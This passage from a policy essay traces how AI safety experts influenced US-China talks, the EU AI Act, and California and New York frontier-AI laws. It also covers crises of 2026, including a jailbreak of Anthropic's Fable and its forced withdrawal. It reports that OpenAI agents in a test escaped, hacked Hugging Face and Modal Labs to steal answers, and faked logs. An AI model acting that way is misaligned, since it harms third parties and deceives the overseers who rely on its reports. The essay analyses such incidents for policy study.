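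Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Afterwards Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), also from Reuters, quotes two versions of the promise from the same interview, one that humans take part in "any military decisions" and another that no "major military operation" starts without a human being involved. The second is much weaker because it would allow a drone to choose its own targets once a person had ordered the attack. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) noted that neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

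The promise also had a precedent in November 2024, when Biden and Xi agreed that humans, rather than AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. As Bessent described it, the promise extends that principle to other weapons, at least in words.

Competition continued alongside the talks. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department moved to tighten limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese firms rent in overseas data centres. Bessent argued that the best defence against dangerous Chinese models was for American laboratories to stay ahead. The two governments have put AI risk on their common agenda and begun to create an institution, but they have not accepted a legal duty or any limit on the models their companies may build.

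### Looking for a path from the scientists to the presidents

No public document shows that the IDAIS scientists caused the agreement of September 2026, and the available evidence points mostly to other people. Bessent said that the work had begun "at President Trump's direction", according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), by the Russian state outlet Sputnik. Officials would naturally credit the president, so this does not exclude advice from scientists. The setting is stronger evidence, because a treasury secretary and Chinese trade officials began discussing the subject in tariff talks, where the two governments already had a working relationship and wanted results for a state visit.

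The former American officials Chow interviewed valued the dialogue because it could show Washington how far Chinese AI had advanced and where it was vulnerable. A government can want that information whether or not it believes AI could cause human extinction.

The incident channel also has an obvious precedent in the "red telephone" of the Cold War, to which some observers compared it. At the same summit, the two armed forces promised to conclude an agreement on crisis communication. The scientists had asked governments in 2023 to track AI incidents and in 2024 to prepare for emergencies together. Their proposals came first, but diplomats have set up hotlines between rival powers for decades. A detail that only the scientists had proposed, such as a particular definition of a reportable incident, would be much better evidence of their influence, but the governments have not published one.

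The agenda item most likely to have come from safety experts is the exchange on testing models before release. Safety researchers helped create that practice, but mainly through the British and American institutes, and IDAIS was at most one of several groups that promoted the idea.

If experts influenced the statement on military decisions, the influence probably came more from other dialogues. The IDAIS scientists have written mostly about how companies develop frontier AI. Fu Ying's centre at Tsinghua has discussed AI and national security with American think tanks for years, and these track-two talks are much closer to what the presidents reportedly agreed. Campaigners against autonomous weapons had also demanded human control long before 2023. To credit either group, a researcher would need briefing papers or testimony from the officials who prepared the Biden and Trump meetings with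 Xi.

Such records may yet appear. The best evidence on the ozone treaty came from cabinet memos that the American government declassified years later, but Chinese archives are much less open. For now, the evidence best supports the view that the dialogues helped Chinese experts build an institution and probably helped make their fears respectable in China. The dialogues seem to have contributed little to American policy. Kalish's argument that rivalry blocked the experts' influence fits 2025 well, when Trump's team publicly dismissed much of the safety agenda, but it fits 2026 less well, because the two governments talked even though the rivalry was as strong as ever.

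Experts may have a better chance of influencing policy now that the leaders have chosen the subject. China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026) reports that specialists met at the Brookings Institution in Washington in October 2026 to discuss practical steps for the new dialogue. Cross would expect them to do well at this stage, because someone has to decide which failures to report, how quickly, and how to describe a dangerous model without revealing how to build it. American law may make it harder to involve the experts who know one another best. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a CnAISDA member whose leaders signed several IDAIS statements, is on the US government's trade blacklist.

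## Binding rules on frontier AI and the experts' part in them

There is no treaty on catastrophic AI risk, but since 2023 the European Union, California, New York and Illinois have all passed binding laws on it for developers of the most capable models. Several of these laws clearly include safety researchers' ideas. The state laws mainly require companies to publish documents and report accidents. The EU's law goes further by letting the European Commission take a dangerous model off the market.

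### Europe's duties for the largest models

The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 as a law about the uses of AI. A program that sorted job applicants, for example, would be subject to rules because a bad decision could harm someone. The proposal had no rules for general-purpose models such as the one behind ChatGPT, but the Act that the EU adopted in 2024 has a chapter on them. It presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its developer used more than 10²⁵ computing operations to train it. The developer must test such a model, including by attacking it, and must also reduce the risks, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents.

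Duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, according to the law firm Cooley. A year later, the Commission gained the power to fine developers for breaches, up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also demand that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and fine the developer if it refuses.

Lawmakers had begun to fill the gap before the experts' public warnings. The member states put general-purpose AI into their draft in December 2022, months before the pause letter. The warnings then seem to have raised the politicians' ambitions. In April 2023 twelve members of the European Parliament who worked on technology law answered the pause letter with their own, sharing its concern and promising rules for "very powerful" AI. That November, France, Germany and Italy tried and failed to replace binding rules for these models with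 self-regulation.

The Act's preamble contains the clearest trace of the safety researchers' ideas. Its list of possible dangers repeats the phrase "unintended issues of control" from the Bletchley Declaration, which governments had signed a month before EU negotiators agreed on the Act. The preamble also mentions models that copy themselves. A preamble creates no duties, but courts and officials use it to interpret the duties that follow.

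The Act does not define an adequate test or safeguard. The Commission's AI Office left that to a Code of Practice, published in July 2025, and appointed independent chairs, mostly academics, to lead the drafting. Yoshua Bengio chaired the group on technical measures against systemic risk. The Code's safety chapter requires every signatory to examine four dangers: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Signatories also promise to proceed with a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable. The Code is voluntary, since developers may show in other ways that they comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, but Meta refused.

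Bengio therefore directly helped decide what a binding law would mean in practice. Politicians had already chosen to impose the duties, and the experts worked out their content. Mai'a Cross expects experts to do best at this technocratic stage.

The EU has since weakened other parts of the Act. The European Parliament (2026) voted 423 to 57, with 174 abstentions, for a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the amendments came into force in July 2026, delayed many duties for high-risk uses until 2027 and 2028, and expanded the AI Office's enforcement role. The core duties for general-purpose models did not change, according to Your AI Reference, a site that follows AI law.

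The rules closest to the safety experts' concerns thus outlasted rules about hiring and other everyday uses, partly because they apply to far fewer companies. The Code may be another reason. Cooley explains that industry and member states objected to the high-risk deadlines because the technical standards were not ready, whereas developers of general-purpose models could already use the Code as a guide to compliance.

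### The American order and its revocation

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023, two days before the Bletchley summit. It relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets presidents direct industry for national defence. Companies had to tell the Commerce Department when they trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ if they used mainly biological sequence data. They also had to report their safety test results and how they protected the model's weights. The order defined the models of concern by their possible use in weapons and cyberattacks and their ability to evade human control through deception.

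Researchers had suggested the main threshold first. In July 2023 Markus Anderljung and colleagues, from universities, think tanks and companies including OpenAI and Google DeepMind, gave 10²⁶ operations as an example in a paper on regulating frontier AI. No public record shows that officials took the number from them, and it also suited officials because it probably covered no existing model. But California and New York later adopted the same number, and because it is arbitrary, its reuse helps to trace the idea.

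Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office. The Commerce Department had proposed a rule requiring quarterly reports but had not finalized it. The duties had no statute of their own and no lasting institution supporting them, so a new president could remove them by signing an order.

### California's first bill

California has had the fullest debate over binding rules, with prominent AI scientists arguing on both sides. Its governor vetoed one bill in 2024 and signed another in 2025.

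State Senator Scott Wiener introduced the first bill, SB 1047, in February 2024. The Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis, *SB 1047*, lists the Center for AI Safety Action Fund as one of the bill's three co-sponsors. In California, a sponsor is an outside group that proposes a bill and often helps to write it. The fund is the political arm of the organisation that published the extinction-risk statement, so safety advocates were involved from the beginning.

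The bill covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and $100 million to train. Before training one, a developer would have needed cybersecurity safeguards, a safety plan and the ability to shut the whole system down. The bill would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and required independent auditors to check their compliance. Companies that rent out large computing clusters would have had to find out whether a customer meant to train a covered model.

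Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell supported the bill. *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* (2024) called it "the bare minimum for effective regulation" and stressed that companies would not need a licence or permission to train a model. Bengio also compared the bill's safety tests to promises that leading companies had already made to the White House, according to IAPP's *California awaits fate of legislature-approved AI safety bill*. On this view, the bill would mainly make voluntary promises binding.

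Opponents included Yann LeCun, Andrew Ng and Stanford's Fei-Fei Li, whose image collection ImageNet helped start the modern boom in AI. Li argued in August 2024 that the bill would punish developers for misuse they could not foresee. She also thought the shutdown rule would discourage programmers from building on open models, which universities depend on. Li had a commercial interest too, since the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which campaigned against the bill, had invested in her company. Ng objected to regulating a general technology instead of its harmful applications.

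The two groups of scientists disagreed about what makes AI dangerous. One group thought the danger lay in the model itself, so the law should regulate developers before they release it. The other thought the danger came from what people do with the model, so the law should regulate users, and duties on developers would mostly slow down useful work. This roughly matches the division Field found among AI researchers between the "agent" and "tool" outlooks.

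Wiener softened the bill that August. THE Journal's *California AI Regulation Bill Moves to Assembly Vote with Key Amendments* (2024) reports that developers would now have to take "reasonable care" instead of giving "reasonable assurance" of safety. The attorney general could seek penalties only after actual harm or when a threat was imminent. Anthropic then told Governor Gavin Newsom that it and similar companies could probably comply. OpenAI's leaders remained opposed, and eight California members of Congress wrote to Newsom that the bill's concerns were "hypothetical", according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local.

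Both chambers passed the bill by wide margins, but Newsom vetoed it in late September 2024. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis of the later bill, reprints much of his veto message. Newsom accepted that the state "cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe". He objected that SB 1047 covered only the largest and most expensive models, though smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and that it ignored whether a model was used in a high-risk setting. The second objection closely resembles the opposing scientists' case, which shows that a split among experts gave him respectable grounds for siding with the industry. But he could have heard the same objection from companies, so the resemblance does not prove that the scientists persuaded him.

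### The governor's working group

After the veto, Newsom asked three academics to lead a working group on frontier models: Li, Jennifer Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, then president of the Carnegie Endowment. Choosing Li gave one of the bill's best-known critics a leading part in designing the policy that followed. It looked as though he might be consulting experts mainly to justify his veto or delay a law.

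The result was less favorable to the industry than that suspicion implies. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), whose writers included Rishi Bommasani and Scott Singer, recommended a "trust but verify" approach. Because developers know most about their own models, the working group wanted the state to make them disclose the risks they find and the safeguards they use, and it wanted outsiders to be able to check. It compared AI developers with tobacco companies, which had hidden what they knew about smoking and cancer. It also recommended that developers report accidents and that employees who expose dangers be protected even when no law has been broken.

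Supporters and opponents of SB 1047 could both accept this programme because people who disagree about how likely a catastrophe is can still want better evidence. The working group asked legislators to consider "marginal risk", the danger a model adds to what search engines and other older tools already create. Researchers can study that without estimating the odds of extinction.

Senator Scott Wiener already had a smaller bill, SB 53, before the legislature, and he expanded it in July 2025, three weeks after the working group finished. His *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* says the new provisions drew on the group's recommendations, and the enacted law credits the group with "sound principles". The expanded bill included duties similar to what the group had recommended. Few other AI measures have such a clear record of experts changing a law.

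International work by scientists also reached the legislators. The committee's analysis of SB 53 quotes the International AI Safety Report on the "evidence dilemma" and cites the extinction-risk statement. However, neither document was the source of the bill's basic idea. Wiener had proposed rules against the same dangers before Bengio's team published even the interim version of the report.

### What survived in SB 53

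Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025. It requires every developer of a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations to publish basic information about the model and report serious incidents. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk, and summarise their risk assessments when they release a model. The law's text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The harm must come from the model helping with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime with no meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control.

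The table compares the two bills with the working group's advice. A dash marks a subject on which the committee's analysis reports no recommendation.

| Idea | SB 1047 | Working group | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which developers | Over 10²⁶ operations and $100 million in training costs | Use adaptable measures, and be wary of company size | Over 10²⁶ operations, with the fullest duties above $500 million in revenue |
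| Safety plan | Required, with reasonable care | Disclose risks and safeguards | Publish a plan and follow it |
| Outside checks | Independent audits | Independent evaluation | Disclose whether outsiders took part |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Compulsory for developers | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Whistleblowers | Protected | Protect more than reports of illegal acts | Protected if their job concerns these risks |
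| Shutdown ability | Required | – | Dropped |
| Ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models | Yes | – | Dropped |
| Checks on customers of computing clusters | Required | – | Dropped |
| Largest fine | 10% of the model's computing cost, 30% for repeat offences | – | $1 million per violation |

Legislators mostly kept the duties that produce information and dropped those that would have let the state intervene. They may have been keeping what the experts agreed on, but the removal of audits from SB 53 suggests that industry opposition mattered too. The working group favoured independent checks, which also produce information, and the bill still included audits from 2030 after the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection strengthened it with more of the group's advice. In early September 2025 the bill's authors removed the audits to meet opponents' concerns. They also cut the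 maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million and took contractors out of the whistleblower protections. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, attributes the weakening to lobbying by the technology industry. It seems that the experts supplied the options and the companies' resistance largely determined how many of them became law.

Newsom's objections to SB 1047 support this reading. He rejected the bill partly because it covered only the most expensive models, yet SB 53 keeps the same computing threshold and reserves its main duties for companies with large revenues. The working group had warned against thresholds based on company size, citing the Chinese firm DeepSeek as a small company with an influential model. The biggest change was that SB 53 demanded less of developers. Anthropic, which supported SB 53, wrote that the bill would formalise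 practices that Anthropic and many of its competitors already followed.

SB 53 is stronger in one respect, because it requires a large developer to comply with its own plan. A company that has promised not to release a certain kind of model breaks the law if it releases one. But the company writes the promise and can change it, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. A $1 million fine is also at most 0.2% of the annual revenue of any company that could face it. Newsom himself said the bill "does a little, not enough", according to *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) by ARI, an advocacy group that favours AI regulation. ARI complains that the state has no systematic way to verify compliance and must rely on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

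### The law's first test

In the summer of 2026 OpenAI disclosed that AI agents in an internal cybersecurity test had reached the internet without permission and hacked another company, Hugging Face, to steal the test's answers. At a hearing on 10 August a state emergency official said the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. Mission Local also found that the law did not cover later disclosures of unauthorised access by agents from Anthropic and Meta.

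The wording helps explain why. Three of the four kinds of reportable incident require that someone was hurt or that a catastrophic risk caused harm. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer, but only if the deception materially raises catastrophic risk and happens outside a test meant to provoke it. The agents had faked parts of their activity logs, so their conduct came closest to the fourth kind. The September 2025 amendments had limited some of the other kinds to incidents that cause harm, so the state may hear about a dangerous failure only after it has injured somebody.

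Outside researchers investigated the hack only because OpenAI allowed them to. They agreed to examine 18 days of activity and not to assess how well the company's safeguards had worked. Compulsory audits would have given the company less control over what was examined. Wiener believes SB 1047 would have covered the incident. Nathan Calvin says the bill would have allowed the state to start setting up audits. He campaigned for it at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund and now works for Encode AI, which also supported it. Both men have an interest in defending the bill, and nobody knows whether an auditor would have noticed the agents in time. Still, OpenAI's leaders, who had opposed SB 1047, have since called for a stronger SB 53.

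In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) defend the law as a first step that gathers evidence for later rules, though they agree that California must ensure it receives enough information about serious incidents. Since working on the study, Cuéllar has joined Anthropic, Dean Ball, an adviser to the project, has joined OpenAI, and Michael Chen has joined the California emergency office that receives the incident reports. Chen's move is what Haas meant by institutionalisation, while the other two show how easily regulated companies can hire experts on regulation.

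### New York follows and Washington objects

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, with support from Hinton and Bengio. The original text barred large developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, much as SB 1047 would have. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December, but only after legislators agreed to rewrite it. She objected that the original imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

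The final version, which Hochul signed on 27 March 2026, largely follows California's law. It uses the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations and the same revenue limit of $500 million, and it drops the ban on deployment. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that legislators cut the maximum penalties to a tenth of the original amounts, leaving $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for any later one. New York goes further than California by requiring developers to report incidents within 72 hours and by letting a new office in the state's financial regulator write additional rules, as *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) explains. The law does not take effect until 1 January 2027.

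Illinois has also enacted a law based on transparency, safety plans and incident reports, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). Experts' ideas therefore spread between states much as Haas expected them to spread between countries, but the compromise spread with them. New York's legislators had passed a stronger bill, and California's law gave their governor a weaker model to copy.

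The federal government has so far failed to override these laws. In December 2025 Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws they thought obstructed a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to DWT's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). But an executive order cannot repeal a state statute, so overriding one would require a court ruling or an act of Congress. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a House draft from June that would have suspended state laws for three years. A safety group objected that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

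In September, Senate negotiators drafted a different bargain. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reports that it would override state AI laws but give AI companies a duty of care and let the federal government block unsafe models. That could be a good trade for safety experts, since no state law now in force gives a government the power to block unsafe models. Congress had passed neither draft by early December 2026. SB 53 states that it does not apply where federal law overrides it, so its survival depends on what Congress does.

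### A treaty about human rights

The first binding international treaty on AI is a convention of the Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation separate from the EU. It requires parties to ensure that AI is used consistently with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and to consider whether to ban uses that conflict with human rights. It also provides for legal remedies and for managing the risks and effects of AI. It sets no computing threshold and does not specifically address extinction or loss of control.

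The timing also counts against crediting the AI safety experts with the treaty. In 2019, long before the pause letter, the Council of Europe set up a committee to study such a treaty. The treaty's subject came from the organisation's own mission, and the experts closest to it specialised in human-rights law. The Council of Europe says academics took part in the negotiations as observers, along with companies and civil society groups.

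The convention does not seem to be in force yet. It takes effect about three months after five ratifications, including three from Council of Europe member states. The Council of Europe (2026) announced that the EU ratified it on 15 May 2026 and that Albania became the 21st signatory a month later. At the end of June, the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* listed the EU's ratification without a date of entry into force. The United States signed in 2024 under Biden, but signing alone does not make it a party. China has not signed.

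Even once in force, the convention would do little to restrain developers. Each party can apply it directly to private companies or deal with them in some other way, and national security is largely exempt. The convention is a real step towards international obligation, but it addresses a different problem from the one the experts warned about.

### Disclosure and the power to stop a model

| Measure | Threshold | Catastrophic risk named? | Can authorities stop a model? | Experts' traceable part | Status in early December 2026 |
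|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ operations, or designation by the Commission | Yes, as "systemic risk" | Yes, by restriction, withdrawal or recall | Bletchley wording in the preamble; academics led work on the Code | In force, with fines possible since August |
| Executive Order 14110 | 10²⁶ operations, 10²³ for biological data | Yes, as a security risk | No | Researchers had suggested the main threshold | Revoked in January 2025 |
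| SB 1047 | 10²⁶ operations and $100 million | Yes, as "critical harm" | Yes, through the courts | A safety group co-sponsored it | Vetoed in September 2024 |
| SB 53 | 10²⁶ operations; $500 million in revenue for the main duties | Yes | No | Followed the working group's report | In force since January 2026 |
| RAISE Act | As in SB 53 | Yes | No | Hinton and Bengio backed the stronger original | Takes effect in January 2027 |
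| Council of Europe convention | None | No | Left to each party | Mainly human-rights specialists | Apparently not in force |

A duty to disclose can still change behaviour. A company that must describe its safeguards may improve them first, and a regulator that receives reports from several developers can notice patterns that no single developer would see. But a developer that discloses a serious risk in California can still release the model. The EU could demand its withdrawal, although the Commission has held its enforcement powers for only four months and has not yet shown that it would use them against a leading American company. When the US government forced a developer to withdraw models in June 2026, it used export controls, which officials could use without any of these laws.

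The experts' part is easiest to see in how the laws define the problem. Legislators would probably have regulated chatbots, deepfakes and automated hiring without safety researchers, but it is hard to think of another group that would have asked for duties triggered by 10²⁶ operations of training, or for a legal definition of a model that evades its developer's control. The EU's law also applies to foreign companies that want to sell a model in Europe. The size of the European market gives them a reason to comply, but the law creates no obligation between states, and an American or Chinese laboratory that keeps a model out of Europe does not have to follow it.

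Kalish wrote before California and New York passed their laws, and the cases studied end in 2024, so the claim that the experts won no lasting influence now needs qualifying for the American states. Great-power rivalry also explains little about California, since Newsom's veto message does not mention China and the September amendments addressed objections from domestic companies.

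## Whether crises made governments turn to the experts

Haas expected a shock to make leaders doubt what they knew and look for advice. Governments faced several shocks in 2026. A new AI model showed it could break into well-tested software, AI agents escaped from a company's test and hacked other firms, and researchers at a leading laboratory said that AI might kill everyone. The US government reacted most strongly to the new model. In June it set up a system for early access to advanced AI and, ten days later, forced Anthropic to withdraw two models. But officials took their advice mainly from companies and security agencies, not from independent scientists. The escape and the warnings led to a new state law and many bills in Congress, but Congress had passed none of those bills by early December.

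### A model that could hack

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model that could find unknown flaws in software and combine them into a complete attack without human help. It found flaws even in code that security researchers had studied for decades. Anthropic first gave the model to 12 American technology and financial firms so that they could repair their systems before criminals had similar tools. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, the outgoing head of the Federal Reserve, soon called Wall Street's chief executives to an urgent meeting about it, according to Fortune (2026). Officials were responding to a demonstrated danger rather than a forecast, as they had with the Antarctic ozone hole.

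The White House drafted an executive order under which companies would let the government examine their most capable models 90 days before release. In *AI Governance by Phone Call*, Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026) recount how it collapsed. The White House invited the leaders of five AI companies to a signing on 21 May and cancelled it about three hours beforehand, when some executives were already on their way. David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former White House AI adviser, had telephoned President Trump that morning and reportedly passed on the industry's fear that a voluntary review would become a licensing system and hand China the lead.

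*Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (Axios, 2026) quotes someone familiar with the discussions who called the order "just something doomers wanted". "Doomer" is a mocking word for people who fear an AI catastrophe. If the remark reflects what Trump heard, the safety researchers' support for testing had become a reason to reject it, even though the draft dealt with hackers, not extinction. Other accounts credit more callers. The Washington Post named Elon Musk and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, but Musk and Meta denied it, according to The Jakarta Post (2026).

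Trump signed a revised order on 2 June. WIRED's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order* credits his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, with reviving it alongside Bessent and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross. Executives at several of the largest AI companies also told the administration that their models would keep getting stronger and that the administration could not put off an order forever. Aides cut the 90 days to 30, and Trump agreed once he thought enough of the industry accepted the order.

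The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), has the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) use classified tests to decide which models are capable enough to be covered. Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order states that nothing in this part authorises a compulsory licence.

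The order adopts testing models before release, a practice that safety researchers had promoted. Frazier and Rozenshtein point out that the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the former AI safety institute, had already signed testing agreements with the leading laboratories. But the order's tests measure only "advanced cyber capabilities". It does not mention models that escape control, which were the safety researchers' main reason for wanting tests, and it gives researchers no role beyond receiving some of the results.

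### Ninety minutes to withdraw a model

On 9 June Anthropic publicly released Fable 5, a version of Mythos with more safeguards. Amazon's researchers soon found a "jailbreak", a way around those safeguards. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the jailbreak on 11 June during a call with White House officials about something else, and that the officials sent him to Bessent. At least five other companies called senior officials that evening and the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

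On 12 June the government gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take down Fable 5 and Mythos 5. When the company did not, the Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals from using them, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone by 10 p.m.

*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) describes this as the first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model. The department probably relied on a rule that lets it require a licence by letter, without public consultation. It had used the same rule to block sales of advanced chips to China, but it is less clear that the rule covers AI models. When someone abroad sends a question to Fable, the model's weights stay on computers that Anthropic controls, and officials have not traditionally treated the use of online software as an export. Rozenshtein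 found the legal basis plausible, but Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told Herrera and Nolan it was "on very shaky legal ground".

The two sides also disagreed about the danger. Sacks said the jailbreak could make a cyber weapon usable. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic replied that the demonstration had found only a few minor, known flaws that other public models could also find. It added that testers, including the US government and Britain's AI Security Institute, had spent thousands of hours on the safeguards before release without finding a general way around them. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and had read Amazon's findings, told Axios that the government's response was "way out of line" with them. Anthropic had chosen to show her the document, so hers was not a neutral review, but officials have published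 no technical assessment of their own.

The order had other causes besides the jailbreak. The NSA was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable's release. Anthropic had widened access to Mythos, and the new users included a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. The administration was also in court with Anthropic, which had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance. An official told Axios that no other model had reached the level of Mythos, while Anthropic's defenders suspected a grudge. Concern about the model's capabilities and resentment of the company may both have played a part.

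Staff from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and from Cairncross's office joined the talks that followed, according to The Deep Dive's *Talks Between Trump Administration and Anthropic End Without Resolution*. In late June the government let more than 100 American companies and agencies use Mythos again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that Anthropic promised to let federal testers see its frontier models before release and to work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the government had worked with the company to "analyze and approve" Fable, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76*. The word "approve" is surprising because the government had disclaimed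 any licensing four weeks earlier.

### A voluntary system that works like a licence

OpenAI was the next to wait for permission, releasing GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners on 26 June at the government's request. The administration cleared a full launch in July. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the government's steps together amount to a licence, though no single step created one. Companies know what happened to Anthropic, so a request now has the force of an order. The think tank is a Democratic-leaning critic of Trump, but one of Axios's sources also called the system a "de-facto licensing regime" the day after the withdrawal.

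The administration reportedly finished the voluntary framework in early August and kept it secret. In October, Adam Conner, who wrote the think tank's analysis, noted on the legal site Lawfare that outsiders still did not know which models the framework covers, who may read it, or whether it stops companies from sharing models with other governments (*The Many Open Questions*, 2026). The last question matters a lot to Britain, because its institute depends on American companies for access to their models. In early November the administration was still refusing to release information on the framework, according to The Information (*Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, 2026).

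One withdrawal and one delayed launch are weak evidence of a settled system, and a future president could drop it. Still, the government did stop a frontier model, which the state laws do not allow and the European Commission has not yet tried. Some safety researchers had long wanted governments to have this power, but it would count as their success only if its content came from their programme, and most of it did not. Officials used a trade law against foreign access to a hacking tool, and they kept their criteria secret, so independent scientists cannot check whether the tests are any good.

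### Whose advice officials took

| Decision in 2026 | Who influenced it, according to press accounts | Independent scientists' reported part |
|---|---|---|
| Shelving the first order, May | Sacks and some technology executives | None |
| Signing the revised order, June | Wiles, Bessent and Cairncross, with support from large AI companies | None directly, though they had promoted testing before release |
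| Withdrawing Fable and Mythos, June | Amazon, at least five other companies and the NSA | None; an outside security specialist criticised it afterwards |
| Restoring both models, by 1 July | Anthropic's technical staff, government testers and cyber officials | None |

Journalists may have missed some advice, and classified work would leave no public trace. The NSA and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation also employ experts, some of whom may belong to the safety community. But an intelligence agency's ordinary job includes asking for controls when a foreign firm may have gained access to an American model, so the request can be explained without a theory of expert networks.

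Cross's view that governments in a crisis listen to those who already have standing explains the pattern better, since few have more standing in Washington than the NSA or the head of Amazon. Security agencies could also test what officials wanted to know, which was whether a model could help someone attack a bank. Safety researchers know more about how a model might come to evade its developers' control, but nobody in the administration seems to have been asking about that in June.

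Politics also decided which government experts had a say. The June order put the Treasury in charge of a new clearinghouse for software flaws. CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* notes that the offices with most of the government's cyber expertise got only consulting roles. Frazier and Rozenshtein complain that the White House has no reliable process for settling disagreements about frontier AI, so policy depends on whoever spoke to the president last. In May, 17 days before the order against Anthropic, they warned that without such a process the government would panic and overreach when a threat appeared.

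### When AI agents escaped

On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped and broken into Hugging Face and Modal Labs. This was the sort of accident that Haas thought would break old habits, and it changed some minds in the industry. Sam Altman called it the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). OpenAI paused some of its training, and Altman, usually an advocate of fast progress, said that companies might have to "pace the rate of AI development". The company later rewrote its safety rules.

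Public authorities did less. Fifteen state attorneys general demanded that OpenAI preserve the evidence, and members of the House proposed a Stop Rogue AI Act. California went furthest, enacting on 9 September the first state law with rules for how independent auditors evaluate AI products, according to the Reuters report *US lawmakers call for new AI rules* (Geo News, 2026). A year earlier, legislators had removed compulsory audits from SB 53 to satisfy opponents. The escape probably helped to revive the subject, and OpenAI said it would support the new law. But safety advocates had already put audits into SB 1047 in 2024, so the escape made an old proposal easier to pass and did not lead legislators to seek new advice.

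In June, Anthropic's models went offline over a flaw that, as far as the company knew, had harmed nobody. When OpenAI's agents broke into two firms, the company itself decided on the pause that followed. These cases don't easily fit any simple theory of shocks, because the size of an accident seems to have mattered less to Washington than whether a foreign rival might benefit.

### Warnings from inside the companies

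A week after OpenAI's disclosure, employees of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the signatories included senior executives. The letter warned that leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. It asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing AI development, in case that became necessary. The blogger thezvi reports in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter as companies.

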